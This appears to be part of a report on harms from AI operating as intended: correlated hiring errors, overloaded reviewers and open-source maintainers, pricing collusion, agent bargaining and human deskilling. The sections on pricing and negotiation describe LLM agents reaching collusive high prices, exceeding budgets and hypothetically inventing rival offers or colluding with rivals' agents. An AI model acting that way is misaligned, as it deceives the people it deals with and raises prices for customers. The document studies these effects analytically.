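The example of the ten employers shows what partial correlation could mean for an applicant. Suppose the probability of being wrongly rejected averages 0.2 across qualified applicants but is higher for some than for others. The more this probability varies between applicants, the more strongly the employers' errors correlate. The following results assume that it follows a beta distribution, a common choice for modelling probabilities that vary.

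| Correlation between employers' errors | Nearest measured case | Chance that all ten reject a qualified applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1 in 10 million |
| 0.2 | Human forecasters | 1 in 530 |
| 0.6 | Different models making estimates | 1 in 18 |
| 1 | One model with fixed answers | 1 in 5 |

The middle rows are only a rough guide to hiring, because the measured correlations come from other tasks.

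In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten models from ten providers repeatedly choose between two invented applicants for a job. At least nine of the ten models turned down the same applicant in 5.6 percent of cases before post-training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, and in 17.3 percent afterwards. Most of the increase probably came from greater agreement about qualifications, which employers would welcome. But post-training also made eight of the ten models less favourable to older applicants. Of the older applicants, 20.1 percent were turned down by at least nine models, compared with 14.5 percent of the younger ones.

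The broadest comparison of suppliers uses much simpler questions. For the October 2026 version of *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 requests such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each. "Oak" made up 95 percent of the trees named. In 28 categories, a single answer made up at least 80 percent of the total. When the models could pick any word, they chose "serendipity" 46 percent of the time. Models that didn't give the most common answer still tended to agree with each other. For example, 91 percent of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard. Answers from the 87 models from major developers were at least as uniform as those from the whole group. In 20 categories with comparable data on people, the most common answer made up 69 percent of the models' answers on average, but only 36 percent of people's first answers.

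Someone who switched supplier would therefore usually still get "oak". But this test shows only that models share defaults when a request gives them little to go on, and an employer would supply a job description and a résumé. Naming a tree also has no wrong answer and harms nobody. Agreement was much lower in some categories, with only 23 percent of answers naming honesty as a virtue. The studies of errors are more relevant to hiring, although the newest models Kim and colleagues tested date from about 2024. Parikh adds evidence that models from 2026 still converge.

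### When everyone sells at once

In finance, correlated decisions can do harm even when each one is sensible. Ten funds that each sell on 5 percent of days will almost never all sell on the same day if they decide independently, but they will do so about one day in 20 if they all follow one model. Their combined sales lower prices, which may lead the model to recommend more selling. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2022 that Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, had raised a similar concern about shared AI models.

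Lending is an older example. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who wrote that lenders' converging methods of credit assessment "failed spectacularly when macroeconomic conditions changed". The failure followed a shock, which supports the comparison with crops, but it is weak evidence of how today's AI models would behave in a crisis.

### Shared models and human bias

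*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that monoculture is less harmful than critics suppose. The paper points out that the number of jobs is roughly fixed. If 90 firms each have one job and 100 people apply, ten people will be left without work whether or not the firms share a model. A firm whose first choice has gone elsewhere hires the next person on its list. The example of the ten employers does not account for this, because each employer in it accepts everyone who meets its standard.

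This is a good reply where places are scarce, though sharing a model can still change who is left out. It is weaker where places are not limited. If ten banks share a fraud check that wrongly flags a customer, that person may be unable to open an account anywhere, and nobody else gains an account as a result.

A shared model can also benefit applicants. Kim and colleagues simulated a market with 60 applicants and 30 jobs. When all firms used one model, successful applicants got jobs at firms they liked better, because the applicants ranked highest by one firm were ranked highest by all and could choose among them. With the shared model, sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of getting a job, compared with a sevenfold increase when firms ranked people at random. Sharing a model therefore reduced the advantage of people with the time and money to apply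 widely.

Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when every decision comes from one algorithm, because a regulator could test it once instead of investigating thousands of managers. But an audit that pools all positions can miss discrimination in individual ones. Across all positions, the pymetrics models recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white ones. This satisfies the "four-fifths rule", a US guideline under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of the highest group's. Bommasani and colleagues examined positions separately and found statistically significant violations of the rule for Black applicants in about 11 percent of them.

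People also have more alternatives when bias varies from one human decision-maker to another than when many organisations use the same biased model. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study in which 21 percent of firms accounted for 46 percent of the racial bias in interview decisions, so an applicant could often find a less biased employer. Bias in a shared model is easier to correct, but until someone corrects it, applicants have fewer alternatives.

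Human decision-makers are not independent either. Hedden and Raghavan note that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with non-native accents. Models should therefore be compared with people who share some errors with one another, as in the second row of the table, not with perfectly independent judges. Hiring managers may well have more errors in common than forecasters do.

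Finally, a shared system could combine many separate judgements. In simulations by Hedden and Raghavan, firms that shared an average of many independent assessments made better hires than firms that each relied on their own, because every decision drew on all the available information. In practice, collecting so many assessments may cost too much. Averaging also helps much less if the assessments contain the same mistakes, as the vote on Colombian law shows.

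Models from different developers can still make the same mistakes. In a small fact-checking experiment, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a checker from another model family shared no fewer errors with the model it was meant to complement than one from the same family did. The largest gain came from the pair of models whose errors differed most. An organisation that wants a second model to catch the first one's errors would therefore do better to compare the two models' mistakes on its own past cases than to rely on their coming from different suppliers.

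## What capable agents do to institutions and markets when there are many of them

AI agents can overwhelm an institution even if they make no mistakes. An agent can write a paper, find a flaw in a program or apply for a job in a fraction of the time a person needs, but there are no more people than before to read the papers, fix the programs and hire staff. In markets, when several sellers let agents set their prices or a buyer's agent negotiates with a seller's, the result depends on how the agents respond to each other, so testing one agent alone reveals little about it.

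### When effort no longer limits what arrives

Many institutions never had to limit what people sent them, because sending something took work. Suppose a scientist values acceptance at a conference as much as 100 hours of free time, and writing up a result takes 20 hours. Writing it up is worthwhile only if the chance of acceptance is above 20 percent. If an agent cuts the writing to one hour, a chance of just over 1 percent is enough. Everyone who submits is acting honestly and sensibly, but reviewers receive papers that scientists wouldn't have written up before.

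A simple queue shows what happens next. Suppose reviewers can clear μ items a week, λ items arrive in an average week, and both arrivals and reviewing times vary at random. In the standard model, the average time from arrival to decision, in weeks, is

*T* = 1/(μ − λ)

The table assumes that reviewers can clear 100 items in a five-day week.

| Arrivals a week | Average time to a decision | Average number of undecided items |
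|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 days | 1 |
| 80 | 0.25 days | 4 |
| 95 | 1 day | 19 |
| 99 | 5 days | 99 |
| 110 | Keeps growing | Grows by 10 a week |

Increasing arrivals from 80 to 99 a week, a rise of 24 percent, makes the average wait 20 times as long. At 110 arrivals a week, the backlog reaches about 520 items after a year, and a new item waits more than five weeks. The formula does not include the quality of the items, so the backlog grows just as fast even if every item deserves attention.

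People who send something bear little of the delay they cause. In the same model, one more item adds a total of λ/(μ − λ)² weeks of waiting for everybody else. At 95 arrivals a week, that is 19 working days spread over the other items, while the new item waits one day. The extra minute that Chicago's emergency callers waited is the same kind of externality.

AI can also make reviewers faster, which raises μ, so the outcome depends on whether AI speeds up checking as much as it speeds up production. When a backlog grows, most institutions eventually spend less time on each item or turn more items away unread, so the harm is worse decisions rather than longer waits.

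### Twice as many papers for one conference

Submissions to the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, roughly doubled in a year. The public list of submissions for 2027 contains 1,665 papers. STOC's explanation of its new rules gives the number for the 2025 and 2026 editions as about 800. This could mean 800 in total, but 800 for each edition is much more likely, because the programme committee thought it reasonable to expect 1,200 to 1,600 papers for 2027 after noting growth of 50 and 66 percent at two similar conferences. Growth at those rates would take 800 papers to between 1,200 and about 1,330, which is within the committee's range.

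The committee attributes the growth to AI, which it says lets people solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The number of submissions grew despite new rules, including a cap per author, that should have limited it. But conferences can also grow because their field attracts more people. Submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, rose from 12,000 to 20,000 and then 60,000 in successive editions, as many newcomers entered the field.

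Authors' own statements give a rough check on how much AI contributed. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August. Only 6 percent credited AI with a substantial research contribution. If none of the 25 percent would exist without AI, then AI increased the number of papers by a third. If only the 6 percent depended on it, the increase was about 6 percent. Both figures are far below a doubling. However, mathematics is a different field, AI use was rising month by month, and some authors may not acknowledge it. STOC suggests that every paper include a paragraph on how its authors used AI, and a count of those paragraphs would be much better evidence.

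A conference has a deadline, so more submissions mean less attention for each paper. STOC's committee has 99 members. If three members read each paper, each member would have to read about 24 papers for 800 submissions and about 50 for 1,665. The committee also expects many more mediocre papers from people who do not know the field's standards, so sound work arriving too fast is only part of its problem. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, observes that papers good enough for a major conference but produced almost entirely by AI are becoming more frequent.

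Feige also thinks that AI can make reviewing faster and better. The largest experiment so far does not settle this. At ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference with more than 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers, the organisers randomly assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned language models or to one that allowed limited help from them. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports almost no effect on decisions, scores or reviewers' confidence. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5 to 7 percent longer. These outcomes do not show whether anyone finished sooner, and the two groups differed less in their use of language models than the rules suggest, because 22.5 percent of the surveyed reviewers under the ban said they had used one anyway.

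A large increase in good papers may not be a harm, since theory conferences exist to encourage new theorems. The stronger complaint is that authors who cannot explain their results take up places and reviewers' time that would otherwise go to authors who can.

### Software flaws are easier to find than to repair

A conference can reject a good paper without endangering anyone. Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, are less free to ignore a security report, because the flaw it describes would remain dangerous.

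Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026, gives security researchers access to the company's most advanced models to find such flaws and get them fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, based on Anthropic's public ledger of the findings as of November 2. The ledger had 7,349 entries, of which 1,654 were duplicates and 419 had been withdrawn, leaving 5,276 separate flaws. It marked 217 of these as fixed, another 4,866 as reported to maintainers and 193 as not yet reported. Garrity's own report, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026), adds that between September 8 and November 2 Anthropic's total of findings grew by 11,813 and the number marked as fixed grew by 15.

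These figures make repair look slower than it is. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, points out that Anthropic's dashboard counts 629 flaws for which a project has published a fix, whether or not the project replied to the report. On that count, about one in eight of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic says it has reported has been fixed. Anthropic also updates the ledger only in occasional batches, and VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which gives it a reason to emphasize the problem. But even with 629 fixes, more than 4,400 reported flaws remain unfixed.

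Slow repair is partly an old problem, since volunteers have always had limited time and a maintainer may sensibly put off a minor flaw, but the rate at which flaws arrive is new. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports more than 29,000 candidate flaws in six months, of which Anthropic's staff and contractors had reviewed about 6,000. The company describes itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity". Its new service, OSS Scanner, sends findings directly to projects that sign up, and Anthropic had already sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything at once. Sending findings this way moves part of the review backlog from Anthropic to the maintainers.

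The best-documented case is curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, used to receive many reports of flaws that AI had invented, and in February 2026 curl stopped paying rewards for reporting flaws because of them. Such reports have almost vanished since the spring. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) says that hundreds of reports had arrived in the preceding months, all involving AI to some extent, and that the current ones are "typically accurate and correct". He finds these much harder to deal with, because nobody can responsibly ignore an accurate report.

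In a weekly update in October, Stenberg mentioned about ten new reports a day. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), the slides for a talk that month, estimated that each report takes hours to days of work. At four hours each, ten reports a day would occupy five people full time. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) described the maintainers as by then "strained, overloaded and brought to the brink". The curl project decided to handle all but the most serious reports in public so that outsiders could help.

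On November 5, OSS Scanner sent curl 45 reported vulnerabilities in one message. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the final verdicts: five were real vulnerabilities, all minor; 36 were ordinary bugs; three were not bugs; and one was completely wrong, with a proposed fix that would have created the flaw it warned of. So 41 of the reports identified something worth fixing, and 11 of the bugs were still waiting two weeks later. Part of this burden comes from malfunction, because the scanner mislabeled 36 ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities. The curl project had also asked for the scan. The stream of accurate reports from everyone else, all trying to help, is a clearer case of harm from AI that works as intended.

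A growing backlog matters more when repairs have a deadline. Researchers who report a flaw usually keep it secret for a time so that the project can repair it first. Starting in January 2027, Anthropic will shorten this period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives a good reason: if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so flaws no longer stay secret for months.

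Suppose a project can handle ten serious reports a week, 9.8 arrive on average, and the maintainers take them in order. The average wait is then five weeks. In the queue model, the share that waits longer than *t* weeks is e^(−(μ − λ)*t*), where μ is 10 and λ is 9.8, so about 8 percent miss a 90-day deadline and 42 percent miss a 30-day one. Anthropic acknowledges the added pressure and exempts findings that no person has reviewed. It also promises to agree on a sustainable pace before it sends one project a large number of reports, which other people with similar tools have not promised.

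The danger to the public has been small so far. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic's work and found evidence that attackers had exploited two. Users also gain from every repaired flaw. The maintainers clearly lose, because they spend their evenings on bugs that, as Stenberg notes, no user had ever run into.

### Applications that tell employers less

Removing the effort from job applications causes a different kind of harm. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that applications through LinkedIn had risen by more than 45 percent in a year. AI probably explains only part of this, since people also apply more often when jobs are scarce. But employers can be worse off when applying takes less effort, even if the number of applications stays the same.

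Tailoring a letter to one job used to take time, and people well suited to the job were more willing to spend it, so a tailored letter signaled ability or interest. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied the platform Freelancer.com and found that employers valued tailored applications highly before language models arrived, but not afterwards. They then simulated a market in which written applications carry no information about ability. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19 percent less often than before, and the least able fifth 14 percent more often.

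The simulation separates the effect of AI from changes in the economy, but it models an extreme case in which letters are worthless and employers have no replacement for them. Employers can set a paid trial task or rely on past ratings, but trials cost more and ratings favour people who already have a record, which puts newcomers at a further disadvantage. Weaker writers who are good at the work may gain, since a clumsy letter no longer holds them back.

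### How pricing software can keep prices high without an agreement

The harm in these cases comes from the number of agents, and would be much the same if they never reacted to one another. Pricing is different, because a seller's best price depends on what its rivals charge.

In an invented example, two sellers each choose a high or a low price every day. The table shows the first seller's daily profit.

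| | Rival charges the high price | Rival charges the low price |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges the high price | 10 | 2 |
| Seller charges the low price | 14 | 6 |

If two sellers competed only once, each would charge the low price, which earns more whatever the rival does, and customers would benefit. But suppose they compete every day, and both charge the high price as long as both did so the day before, while any price cut leads to two days of low prices on both sides. A seller who cuts the price gains 4 today but loses 4 on each of the next two days, for a net loss of 4. Both prices therefore stay high, although the sellers have never spoken and each is only protecting its own profit.

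Software can arrive at this pattern by trial and error. One simple method, Q-learning, keeps a table with an estimate, *Q*, of the long-run profit from each price *p* in each situation *s*, such as yesterday's pair of prices. After each round it updates the entry for the price it chose:

*Q*(*s*, *p*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *p*) + α [profit + δ × the highest *Q* in the new situation]

Here α determines how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ how much future profit counts. With two such programs, learning can go as follows:

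1. Both programs try prices largely at random. Each finds that the low price earns more on the day.
2. Both therefore choose the low price often, and each earns 6.
3. Sometimes random trials put both at the high price. Each earns 10, and the estimate for staying there rises.
4. If one then cuts its price, the other's best response is often to charge the low price too. The poor days that follow lower the first program's estimate for cutting.
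5. As the programs make fewer random trials, they settle on the high price, together with low prices after any cut.

Nobody programmed the software to retaliate or told it to cooperate. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) calls high prices that arise this way "autonomous algorithmic collusion."

The experiment that made this concern widely known is by Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020). They let Q-learning programs compete in a simulated market and measured the result with an index of profit:

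Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

In the invented example, competitive profit is 6 and monopoly profit is 10, so an average profit of 9 gives an index of 0.75. With two sellers, the programs typically reached an index between 0.7 and 0.9. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both then gradually returned to the old level. This response matters because high prices alone could mean that the programs had failed to learn to compete.

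The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this. A seller that changed its price once a day would need more than a thousand years to complete 500,000 rounds. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, examined in detail how the algorithm works and saw no immediate reason for alarm.

### Language models need much less practice

A language model's training text contains a great deal about business and price wars, so it does not have to learn pricing from scratch. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put agents based on GPT-4 in a simulated market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw past prices and results and could leave notes for itself. The instructions were to seek long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The agents quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level. At one price a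 day, 300 rounds take about ten months, so the objection that algorithms need too long to learn to collude is much weaker here.

The wording of the instructions had a large effect on prices. Fish and colleagues compared two prompts that a seller might easily regard as interchangeable. The prompt that included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually brings more sales led to lower prices, though they were still above the competitive level. They also analysed the text the agents produced while deciding and found that concern about price wars contributed to the high prices. The paper's August 2026 version extends the results to auctions.

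Sellers can also avoid competing by dividing up the market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several products to supply, and each product's price fell as its total supply rose. The agents divided the products between them, so each faced little competition and didn't have to monitor a rival's prices.

Two studies from 2026 tested how easily collusion between AI agents breaks down. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* compares prices with the competitive benchmark, the Nash equilibrium.

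| Sellers' agents | Price relative to the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient language-model agents | +22% |
| Three | +36% |
| Four | +11% |
| Five | +3% |
| A language-model agent against a Q-learning program | Close to competitive |

If competition would set a price of $10, customers would pay $13.60 with three such agents and $10.30 with five. In theory, more sellers usually mean lower prices, but prices rose when a third agent joined the first two, which is a reason to trust the general pattern more than the exact numbers. Agents instructed to care little about future profit priced competitively, consistent with the example above, where a price cut raises profit now and lowers it later. The Q-learning program never learned to recognize the language model's attempts at cooperation, and the two did not sustain high prices within 1,000 rounds.

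Buying agents from different companies does not necessarily protect customers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) tested mixtures of language models and found that variety alone did not reduce collusion. Only markets in which every firm used a different model were significantly less collusive than the average market with a single model. A single participant could also determine the level or stability of prices across the market. The two studies are compatible, since a language model and a Q-learning program have far less in common than two language models do. The result for mixed language models resembles the one for hiring models, where changing supplier restored only some independence.

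### Evidence from real markets

These experiments leave out much that keeps prices down. The simulated markets have a few sellers and simple rules for how customers respond. A real seller that keeps its prices a third above the competitive level attracts new competitors, and a manager who notices falling sales may override the software. Demand also shifts, so a rival may cut its price just to clear stock, and an agent that mistakes this for undercutting can start a price war. But some markets resemble the simulations, such as those where two or three firms sell nearly identical goods and can see each other's prices.

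In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They could not observe which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in pricing behaviour, such as much more frequent price changes. After adoption, profit margins rose only at stations with competitors nearby. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both adopted the software. The 2020 working paper put that increase at 28 percent, and it appeared only about a year after both had switched.

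Learned cooperation would produce this pattern. If better demand forecasts were the cause, they should also have helped local monopolists, and they should have helped a station whether or not its neighbour adopted the software. But some of the inferred adoption dates may be wrong, and the study could not examine how the software worked. The software also predates language models.

Software can also raise prices through speed alone. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, studied online shops selling allergy medicines. Some updated prices several times a day and others once a week. If a fast shop always undercuts a slow one within hours, the slow shop gains little from a price cut and stops making them. The fast shop can then charge more as well. Brown and MacKay estimate that this difference in speed raised average prices by about 5 percent. A simple pricing rule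 can produce this effect without learning or retaliation, and each shop can defend its rule as ordinary competition.

Together, the field studies are good evidence that pricing software can raise prices in markets with few sellers. The laboratory evidence on language-model agents is strong, but how much of the effect would remain with real customers is not yet known.

### When agents bargain for people

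Agents can also work for customers. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) cites a blueprint from Anthropic for building both shopping agents and merchant agents, which may soon have to deal with each other. Suppose a seller would accept $60 for a used bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $100. Evenly matched agents might settle on $80, leaving each side $20 better off. If the seller has the better agent and it gets $88, the buyer still gains $12. That is $8 less than with evenly matched agents, but the buyer sees only that the bicycle cost less than the $100 it was worth to them.

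In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had agents based on different models negotiate as buyers and sellers of consumer goods. Some agents got significantly better results than others for the people they represented, and the paper describes such bargaining as inherently imbalanced.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold personal belongings on behalf of 69 employees. In some runs, each person got either a stronger or a weaker model without knowing which. The stronger model sold the same item for two to three dollars more and bought items for two to three dollars less, when the median price was $12. People with the weaker model still considered their deals about as fair as people with the stronger model considered theirs. The participants were colleagues at an AI company trading cheap goods, so the size of the gap may not carry over to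 negotiations over a car or a salary. The failure to notice the gap seems more likely to carry over, because people rarely see the deal a different agent would have made.

Businesses have more reason to pay for a good agent than their customers do. An agent that gains a dollar per transaction is worth $1 million a year to a shop with a million annual sales, but only $200 to a customer who makes 200 purchases a year. Both sides may also spend money to no effect. Suppose a bicycle would sell for $80, and a better agent costs $5 and moves the price by $8 in its user's favor. Either side gains $3 by buying the agent if the other does not. If both buy one, the price stays at $80 and each is $5 worse off.

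People already differ in how well they bargain, however, and many dislike it or give up too early. A cheap agent could help them more than it helps a confident negotiator. Whether agents make outcomes less equal depends on whether good agents will be more evenly distributed than bargaining skill is now, which none of these experiments measured. A better negotiator also doesn't always win at the other side's expense, since an agent that reaches a deal where two people would have walked away leaves both sides better off. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which people wrote instructions for agents that then took part in more than 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents did better overall, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share.

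### Where intended operation ends

An agent makes many choices that its deployer never sees, so it is harder to tell whether an agent is working as intended than whether a scheduling program is. The earlier test still helps, which is to ask whether a deployer who saw everything the agent did would say that this was not what they wanted.

Some agents in these experiments clearly did not work as intended. Zhu and colleagues found agents that spent more than their budget or accepted unreasonable deals. In *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market built by Microsoft researchers, Bansal and colleagues (2025) found that buyers' agents strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which gave a fast response 10 to 30 times the advantage of a good one. No customer wants an agent to behave in these ways, so the resulting losses come from malfunctions, which better testing of a single agent could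 find. But when a buyer pays $88 because the seller's agent argued well, both agents have worked as intended.

How to classify an agent's deception depends on what its deployer would accept. If a seller's agent invents a rival offer and the seller is appalled to learn of it, the agent has failed. If the seller told the agent to do whatever works and is pleased with the result, the problem is the seller's purpose, and the case is closer to misuse.

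High prices are the hardest to classify. A seller that tells its agent to coordinate with a rival has an unlawful purpose in most countries, so the case falls outside harm from intended operation. An agent that disobeys its instructions by contacting a rival's agent to fix prices is not working as intended. But if a seller asks only for long-run profit and its agent avoids price wars, the seller gets what it asked for while its customers pay more, and the case meets all four conditions.

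In that last case, high prices can go from a side effect to part of the seller's aim without any change in the software. This happens if the seller tries several prompts, notices that one keeps rivals' prices high, and adopts it for that reason. A seller who happened to write the same prompt on the first day would have no such aim, but an outsider who saw only the prompt and the prices could not tell the two sellers apart.

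## Loss of human skill and influence when AI does the work well

When an AI agent handles nearly every negotiation or bug report, the person it works for gets little practice at either. Skills weaken without practice, and beginners who never practise do not acquire them. More reliable AI can make this worse. Suppose software receives 200 cases a month and an employee takes over the ones it cannot handle. If the software fails on one in ten, the employee gets 20 cases to practise on, but if it fails on one in 200, the employee gets only one, probably a hard one. If the software does not flag its failures, the employee also has to find that case, which takes much the same knowledge as doing the work.

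### Doctors who worked with AI

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres then used it on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare unassisted examinations from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

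| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unassisted rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. If AI caused the drop, the software did harm while working as intended, and the harm fell on patients who had no part in the decision to buy it.

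The main objection is that the study was observational: doctors were not randomly assigned to work with AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that the heavier workload could explain the drop. Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find.

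The last row of the table fits these objections. Tired doctors or a different mix of patients would lower detection on all days, and the AI would offset part of the drop on the days it was used. Lost skill could produce the same pattern, however. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination also barely changed, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that this is hard to reconcile with a loss of skill, although advanced adenomas are usually larger and so easier to spot.

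A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7 percent of examinations before the AI period and 30.0 percent after it.

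The two results conflict less than they seem to. The rate for the six experienced doctors in Norway went from 28.3 to 27.2 percent, and the confidence interval allows for a fall to about 23 percent. The Norwegian doctors had also stopped using AI by the time of the last measurement, while the Polish doctors were still switching between days with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the effect may disappear once the AI is gone. In that case, the Polish doctors had become less attentive but had kept their skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, classes the Polish finding as a "signal" that needs further testing, which seems about right.

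### Learning with AI

Randomised experiments provide firmer evidence about people who are still learning. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks that required a software library they had never used. Half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the assisted group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the others 67 percent. The assisted group was not significantly faster at the tasks. The largest gap in quiz scores was in debugging, the skill people need to check code written by AI.

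Scores varied with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns of use. In the three where people kept thinking for themselves, for instance by asking for explanations, average scores ranged from 65 to 86 percent, compared with 24 to 39 percent in the other three. The groups were small, and people chose their own approach, so the keenest learners may simply have asked more questions.

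Students show a similar gap between practice and tests. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Those who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did 48 percent better during practice and 17 percent worse in a later exam without it. A second version of the assistant, which guided students, reduced this loss.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 adults in total. Participants worked on problems with or without GPT-5, then everyone got three more to solve alone. They could skip any problem without penalty.

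| Experiment | Solved alone, after using AI | Solved alone, no AI earlier | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, no AI earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row exaggerates the effect because the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems. This removed 43 of the 163 participants without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, since the AI could solve the problems for them. The second experiment used a test beforehand instead. The gap shrank to 6 points, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. People who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems alone, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent.

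The assisted group probably did worse because they had practised less just before the test and were less willing to make an effort, since a session of 10 to 15 minutes cannot erase what an adult knows about fractions. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they cannot say whether the effect lasts. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested 55 students again after 48 hours. Of those who had worked alone, 65 percent could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 45 percent of those who had used AI, but this is a narrow measure of learning. The longest study, a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues summarised in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), covers 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. It estimates that adopting AI raised their homework scores and lowered their closed-book exam scores. The students were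 not randomly assigned to use AI, so those who adopted it may have differed in other ways.

AI can also improve learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports a 211-person trial by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised participants' scores by 0.27 standard deviations when they later worked without it. Most of the gain persisted a week later, and it came mainly from people who asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they could no longer use it.

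So the harm is avoidable, but employers have limited reason to avoid it. A beginner who stops to understand the code works more slowly today, and the benefit may go to their next employer. Output is also a poor measure of what people have learned. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people's performance with AI systematically overstated how well they did alone afterwards.

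### When losing a skill is harmless

Losing a skill does little damage if a substitute is nearly always available and the skill is not a step towards others. Few people today can shoe a horse, for example, and hardly anyone is worse off for it. A calculator can handle fractions, but Liu and colleagues point out that a student who never understands them cannot go on to algebra.

How often AI must be available for patients to benefit depends on how much it helps doctors and how much their unaided skill declines. Suppose that AI raises a doctor's detection rate from 28 to 34 percent when it is on, while the unaided rate falls from 28 to 22 percent. Patients as a group then benefit as long as the AI runs in more than half of examinations. The benefit can be large. In a Swedish breast screening trial that Sánchez reviews, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut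 radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent. Radiologists get much less practice as a result, but it would be strange to give up the extra detected cancers to preserve that practice.

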